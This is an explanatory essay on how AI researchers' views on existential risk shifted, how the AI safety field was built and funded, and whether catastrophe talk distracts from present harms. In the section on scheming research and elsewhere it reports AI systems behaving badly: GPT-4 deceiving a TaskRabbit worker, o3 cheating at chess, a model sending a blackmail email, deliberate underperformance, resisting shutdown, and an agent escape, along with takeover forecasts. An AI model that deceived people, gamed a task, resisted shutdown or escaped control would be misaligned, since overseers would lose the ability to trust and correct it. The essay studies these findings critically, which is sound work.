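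LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He said it is premature to discuss how to make a superhuman machine safe until somebody has a basic design for one as clever as a dog. He thinks language models do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to work out how to make better designs safe as they build them, as they did with jet engines. *Why do Experts Disagree* gives his estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as effectively zero, and that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, as 99%.

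LeCun's claim that language models would soon reach their limits has held up poorly, at least for work that people do at a computer. More capable models do not by themselves refute his separate claim that machines will not have a drive to preserve themselves unless somebody builds it in.

### What researchers say when somebody asks them

A few famous conversions cannot show what most researchers think. In an early attempt to find out, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached roughly human level.

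The best series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two surveys and compares them with the first. In the table, "high-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

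| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability that high-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability that it turns out "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which it has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
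| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster did not change in seven years, but support for safety research grew, and the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Although Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, the average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell that year from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts had invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but this does not explain the fall, because those from the added venues gave much the same answers as the others.

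These numbers are less reliable than they look. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. One group estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In that group, 47% answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this happens because humans are unable to control AI. That is only one way the outcome could happen, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself, yet 51% of this group answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%.

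The wording of the question moved dates even further. People asked for a probability by a fixed year put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice as far as people asked for a year at a fixed probability. Asking about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task* moved the answer from 2047 to 2116. Careful reasoning about the same future would not produce a gap of nearly 70 years, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain it.

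Critics have mostly attacked the sample and the questions. If people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, the 5% could be inflated. Grace answers this well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that worried respondents produced the figure, but it raises another doubt, because 5% may be what people write when they think something is improbable and have never considered it closely.

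Self-selection can skew results much more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism, and that such speculation distracts from urgent existing problems. His point about mechanisms is fair. The respondents' priorities were closer to his than the headlines suggested. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. 55% thought that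 people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents. Two newer studies used different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them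 most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted a good deal in three years, though the two surveys had different questions and different respondents.

### Who would sign what

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give reducing the risk of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had suggested using a single sentence so that more people could agree to it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. So did Eric Horvitz and Selman, who in 2009 had reported their colleagues' scepticism about losing control of AI.

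The 2023 sentence proposed no specific action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 sentence, did not. They may have been sincere in 2023 and still think a prohibition unworkable, but their absence means that a signature from 2023 can't be taken as support for stopping development.

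*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, falls somewhere between the two. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not exist.

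Signatures are good evidence of what well-known people will say in public, but they don't reliably show average opinion, because nobody counts the people who read a statement and decline to sign.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The 2009 panel met after decades of overoptimistic forecasts. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since things they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

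Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, but the score had already reached 94% by September 2026. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

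"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group of mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level machines by 2040 and feared the consequences. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

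In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' record since then is a reason to trust their figure less, to the extent that it assumed slow progress. But it doesn't justify any particular higher figure, because they could be wrong about how fast AI advances and still be right that people will keep control of it.

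### Capabilities, arguments and permission

The arrival of new AI capabilities fits the timing best. Selman pointed to machine perception, and Hinton and Bengio to language models. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes a similar point about I. J. Good's old idea of AI systems that design better AI systems. The idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but AI can now program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods. In November 2026 a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, led many people to bring their forecasts forward again. One was Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

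But improved capabilities cannot be the whole cause, because they alarm only people who already have a reason to think a machine might pursue the wrong goal. LeCun saw the same progress and remained unconvinced. The researchers in Grace's surveys moved their forecasts 13 years earlier in a single year without raising their median estimate of the probability of disaster.

That reason has to come from argument. The main arguments were in print by 2014 and Bengio had known them for years, so they do not explain why he changed his mind in 2023. They may have slowly persuaded a wider group. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's warning that a very capable system may do what people literally request rather than what they meant. 54% of respondents rated this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and researchers rated it more important than they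 had in 2016. But most did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, which is close to the polite indifference that Krueger describes.

Whether researchers felt free to voice concern is harder to measure, but what they wrote in surveys did not match what they said to each other. As early as 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet in those years Krueger's colleagues changed the subject when AI risk came up. Speaking up could draw criticism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects the words critics had used for people who worried, including "luddite", "paranoid" and "crypto-religious". It also reports that after Yampolskiy and others wrote about deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about how such work might affect the field's funding. The insults are real quotations, though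 Yampolskiy is hardly neutral. He compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and the consensus he accuses them of rejecting is that of AI safety researchers, who chose the subject because they were worried.

On this view, Hinton made the worry respectable in 2023 among people who already half held it. The text accompanying that month's statement gave this as its purpose, noting that it was still difficult to speak up about extreme risks. Something similar happened inside the companies in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then spoke up too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem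 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate would not have been unusual in the 2022 survey, where nearly half the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but they answered anonymously.

Eminence alone was not enough to change minds, though, since most AI researchers ignored Hawking and Russell in 2014. Hinton and Bengio had invented much of the method that was working, and they spoke out within months of ChatGPT's release, when their colleagues could try it for themselves. The new capabilities probably started the shift, and researchers then felt freer to voice concern, which changed what they said in public much faster than what they privately believed.

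## How did the worry become a research field, and what did that route cost?

When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI risk in 2023, a research field on the subject already existed. A few philosophers, programmers and donors had spent nearly twenty years on field-building, the deliberate creation of a research community through grants, fellowships, conferences and courses. Most of this community developed outside computer science departments, so it could move quickly, but it was also rather closed.

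### Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave the university over £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

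AI was not the Future of Humanity Institute's main subject at first. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Their first large project studied the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was willing to fund, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to get funding. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

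In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its researchers studied AI alongside engineered pandemics, climate change and other dangers. Two famous universities now had centres that studied AI risk, but neither centre belonged to a computer science department, and the people who built AI systems could still ignore both.

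### Puerto Rico and the cleaning robot

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Even researchers who were not worried could sign, because the letter called for more research and not for a slowdown. Elon Musk then gave $10 million. That July the institute divided about $7 million, some of it from another foundation, among 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Many of the recipients were university computer scientists.

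*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, gave researchers five problems to work on and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They argued that researchers could study accidents in machine learning without bringing up superintelligence, and that talk of extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague.

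One of the problems was side effects, the damage that a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker does to things its goal leaves out. In the paper's version, a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it gains nothing by going round the vase. Engineers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything that a robot should leave alone. The paper therefore considers a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings, so that the robot maximises

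task reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and a reference state),

where λ sets how much disturbance matters. The difficulty is choosing the reference state. If it is the room as the robot found it, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. Engineers can avoid this by using the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But then they have to define "doing nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can hurt somebody.

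A graduate student can simulate a robot that knocks over a vase, count the breakages and write a paper about it, which nobody could do with the paperclip machine. But the restatement left out machines that hide what they are doing or try to stop people from switching them off, and Bostrom's fear of extinction depended on machines like that.

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016, did study whether a robot would let people switch it off. Russell and three colleagues described a robot that is unsure what a person wants. Suppose its next action is equally likely to benefit the person by 10 units or harm them by 8. The expected gain is 1 if the robot acts at once and 0 if it switches itself off. If it proposes the action first, and the person switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, the expected gain is 5. The robot therefore has a reason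 to let people switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what people want, and it weakens if people often judge badly.

Berkeley's centre began with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The field has grown since the centre opened. A keyword search of preprints, which are papers posted before journal review, finds 351 on AI safety from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

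### Bioethics, cryonics and nanotechnology

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how other young fields had grown, partly to apply the lessons to AI. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) found that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. They explain much more of the growth in some fields than in others, because some fields grew mainly because of outside events.

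His most successful case was bioethics. For much of the twentieth century, the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. Heart transplants and research scandals made these questions urgent in the 1960s, but most doctors saw them as a distraction. Theologians and philosophers began working on them full-time, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations and other funders. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they could turn to these bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools required one by 1984. Muehlhauser thinks that $10–20 million of early funding probably played a major part, but he adds that the funders were lucky.

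Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did much worse. Cryonicists freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnologists wanted to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates in both fields courted the public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in related fields. The scientists retaliated, and by one cryonicist's account, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue blocked cryonicists from joining their societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure whether these quarrels mattered. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

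Until about 2014, AI safety looked more like cryonics than bioethics, in that its founders reached the public first while most academics kept their distance. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with helping to draw them into the field. Some of its people also came from similar movements. Eric Drexler founded molecular nanotechnology, but the American government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded him. He later became a senior researcher at FHI.

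AI safety escaped that fate partly because people inside machine learning, such as Amodei and Russell, restated its problems in terms their colleagues respected, and partly because donors funded the obvious things. The field was also lucky that the technology its researchers had been worrying about arrived, whereas cryonicists have never revived anybody.

From then on, the field's history most closely resembles that of bioethics. AAAI's panel had recommended research in 2009 without saying who should do it, much as American doctors had left ethics to whoever was interested. When governments wanted advice in 2023, the people who had spent years on the subject were the obvious people to ask. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, became head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute. But bioethicists ended up on committees that nearly every American hospital has and that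 the hospitals' accrediting body backs, whereas many AI safety researchers went to work for the AI companies, which can overrule them.

Another of Muehlhauser's cases helps to explain which parts of the field grew. He suspects that neoliberal economics succeeded mainly because its recommendations benefited big business and rich people, who could afford to promote it. Something similar may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped to create the technique. The training also makes chatbots more useful, and every major developer adopted it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pioneered, had no similar commercial demand, and it has shrunk.

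### The case for staying outside

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

Former staff told Ough that they believed the university wanted to throttle their work. They had invented a unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had once taken to get a small grant into the institute's account. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a forecasting project to cover the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the university could not easily accept it, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside programmers, and the expansion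 never happened.

Some of FHI's own people also faulted the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff once bought a SIM card for a guest, forgot to cancel it and left the faculty to pay the monthly bill. In his 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough heard mostly from FHI's people, since Oxford sent only a general statement and the faculty's chair declined to comment. Even so, their evidence suggests a mismatch between FHI and the faculty more than a plot. The philosophers valued articles in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change what people did, and it had grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

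Researchers also had more general reasons to think that a university was the wrong place for this work. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department could afford. Federal agencies had little interest in alignment research. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that three months in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before publication, was also working poorly, and overworked reviewers were handing papers to ChatGPT.

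Universities' neglect of the subject was a good reason to build a separate field in 2005, or even in 2015. It is a weaker reason now that students are asking computer science departments to teach it. Speed is still a good reason, because a finding about a model loses much of its value once a newer model has replaced it. But the need for speed doesn't justify avoiding outside criticism after publication. When Krueger asked colleagues outside universities why they did not submit to the usual conferences, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

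### How the community makes knowledge

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, began studying the field with four colleagues, much as an anthropologist might study a laboratory. They were interested in its "epistemic culture", meaning the shared habits by which a group produces and judges knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, summarises their argument. The communities concerned with existential risk, effective altruism and the far future had merged into one, and four mechanisms held it together. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.)

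Online forums such as LessWrong and career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours bring people into the field. Forecasts of when AI will reach human level present the problem as urgent. Research papers give people a way to work on it, and prize competitions pay outsiders to try. These activities reinforce each other. Someone who reads an alarming forecast on a forum may win a grant to do research, then post the results on the same forum, where new recruits read them.

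In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed recalled meeting mostly earnest people, but said that members of the community posted research on web forums without peer review and built on each other's work very quickly. The community had also set up its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. Ahmed pointed out that 80,000 Hours had recommended the subject because it was neglected, which was no longer true. Ahmed also wanted somebody to ask the field's leading figures what the world could lose if they were wrong.

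This account explains how the community's beliefs spread, but not whether they are true. Physicists also have career advisers, prizes and favourite websites, and Ahmed accepts that AI safety researchers use think tanks and polls like everybody else. Some people expected drastic change within three to five years, and Ahmed wondered what excuse they would give when it did not come. Events since then have favoured them, at least on how fast AI would improve.

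The complaint about closed circles is harder to answer. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Researchers who study language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, kept rediscovering existing methods. Peer review exists partly to prevent this kind of wasted effort.

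### Nim Chimpsky

Members of a closed community who all fear the same thing may start to see it everywhere. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has happened in research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Those attempts looked like a triumph at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when he recorded and counted every exchange between Nim and his trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Without prompting, Nim produced strings with no grammar, such as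 a 16-sign demand for an orange, and seemed to be signing until food arrived. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in the study of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without a control condition. They have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and they describe models in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. In one often-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but the result also fits a simpler explanation,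 that the model was following instructions.

Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish some maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, the result sounds like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same test with desserts, by telling a model to recommend one and then letting it learn that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the alarming result may be due more to the shutdown story than to the model itself.

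They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. They accept some results, including that OpenAI's o3 model cheated by trying to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. They also note that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they discuss had passed peer review, though their own paper was also released as a preprint.

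The comparison with apes works better for claims about what a model intends than for claims about what it does. Unlike an ape that only appears to talk, a model that sends a blackmail email has actually done it, even if it was in some sense playing a part. But a contrived scenario can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Incidents such as the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 are better evidence of that, because staff noticed only afterwards, so it is hard to argue that they coaxed the agents as Nim's trainers coaxed him.

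### Who pays

A few donors paid for most of this. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The foundation has three teams that deal with AI risk. Asya, who works there, writes that the team for training and recruiting people gave away over $150 million in 2025. Some of that may have gone to work on other catastrophic risks.

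In 2023 that team asked 329 people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent put a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. The foundation chose whom to ask, so the figure does not describe the whole field, but it suggests that programmes and organisations funded by one donor had influenced many careers.

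Such dependence is risky because the donor can disappear. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, announced plans to give about $160 million across its causes. By one count, it had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety projects when his exchange went bankrupt that November. Some recipients had to give money back.

A dominant donor can also shape what people study, or whether they criticise the donor. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and it also funds *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI. Muehlhauser wrote his case studies for Coefficient Giving. All three have published awkward things about the field despite this funding. But anyone looking for an independent history of AI safety will find that the same foundation paid for a good deal of what has been written.

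Governments could offer an alternative. A compilation of 323 dated events from the field's history lists about $764 million in grants and programmes, of which philanthropists account for about $415 million, governments for about $339 million and companies for the rest. In 2026 its compiler concluded that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, but these totals do not support that for the period as a whole.

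Even that comparison overstates the governments' share. Much of the government money is announced budgets, including a five-year Canadian one and a four-year Australian one, whereas most of the philanthropic money has been paid out. The list also includes only $177 million of identifiable grants from Open Philanthropy, though the foundation's yearly totals up to 2024 come to about $305 million. Using those totals raises the philanthropic share to more than $540 million. The compiler also had no total for 2025, when Asya's team gave away almost as much as the $159 million that the list attributes to the British government's AI safety institute altogether.

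Governments paid for almost none of this work before 2023 but now pay for a large part of it, which gives researchers somewhere else to work. Summerfield and his co-authors wrote their criticism of the field while working at the British institute.

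## Has attention to catastrophe drawn attention away from present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after Hinton, Altman and others signed the sentence about extinction, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

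*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the critics Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. These harms already have victims, and regulators could act on them without settling any argument about superintelligence.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) argues that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful and support the idea that America must keep those systems from China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most mental tasks.) It says the warnings have also reduced the policy debate to a quarrel over whether to speed AI up or slow it down. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) more specifically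 accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and existential risk to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods, so that armed forces can adopt AI under lower safety standards.

The claim that extinction talk drives the AI race is doubtful, partly because of a case the AI Now Institute itself describes. In the 1980s, when hardly anyone in government was worried about AI risk, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative because it feared Japan and hoped for new military technology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the recent boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more worried. Officials may still use the language of safety to justify a race they want for other reasons.

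Some critics accept part of the worry about catastrophe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to a debate in which AI must be either humanity's saviour or its destroyer.

### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, the philosopher who helped found Cambridge's centre on existential risk, and Matthew Connelly answered the editorial in a letter that Nature printed that October. The next year, Price argued more fully in the article *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

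Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude standard for AI. Anyone who wants to set the danger of extinction aside would therefore need to be extremely confident, just as a prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than the defence.

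One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that this rule favors whoever describes the biggest disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The surveys behind these figures are shaky, but their median of 5% would have to be 500,000 times too high for the risk to be one in 10 million.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss people like Stuart Russell as fearmongers, which Price thinks the editors did. The rule shows that the danger deserves some attention, but not how much, and the editors were complaining about how much it got. On that point, Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both. He also quotes a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which points out that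 today's decisions about a technology may constrain later ones. Price concedes that time and money are finite, so the two concerns could compete, though they need not.

Whether concern about catastrophe competes with concern about present harms depends on which kind of attention critics mean. Talk of extinction might change what the public worries about, where research money and people go, or what governments act on, and it could change any one of these without the others.

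### What the public worries about

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, either about AI as a catastrophic threat, about the harm it does now or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

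Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
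| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected their results for testing so many. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it is evidence against distraction. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The catastrophe headlines did raise people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But even these readers thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

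This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but it can't show what years of coverage might do. A survey respondent can also rate both dangers highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

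### Where money and researchers go

Donors who fear catastrophe, above all Coefficient Giving, have given far more to AI safety than campaigners against biased AI usually receive. But there is little sign that this money was diverted from work on present harms. In August 2023, soon after the wave of extinction headlines, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its grant two years earlier. That November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These figures cannot show what donors would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. But many of the safety field's donors came to AI because of existential risk and would probably not have paid for research on biased lending.

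AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller searched for keywords in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. The nearly equal totals do not suggest that one field is crowding out the other. But two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, and the count leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

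Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They used several measures of separation:

- **Collaboration.** 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. With two camps of similar size, random pairing would give about half.
- **Distance.** Moving from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.
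- **Dependence on a few people.** The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields.

The first measure is the most striking. The last is less so, because with shuffled labels the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes. In most academic networks a few people write with many others, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The two camps also overlap more than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests, since 51% of authors in the network had published work containing terms from both fields.

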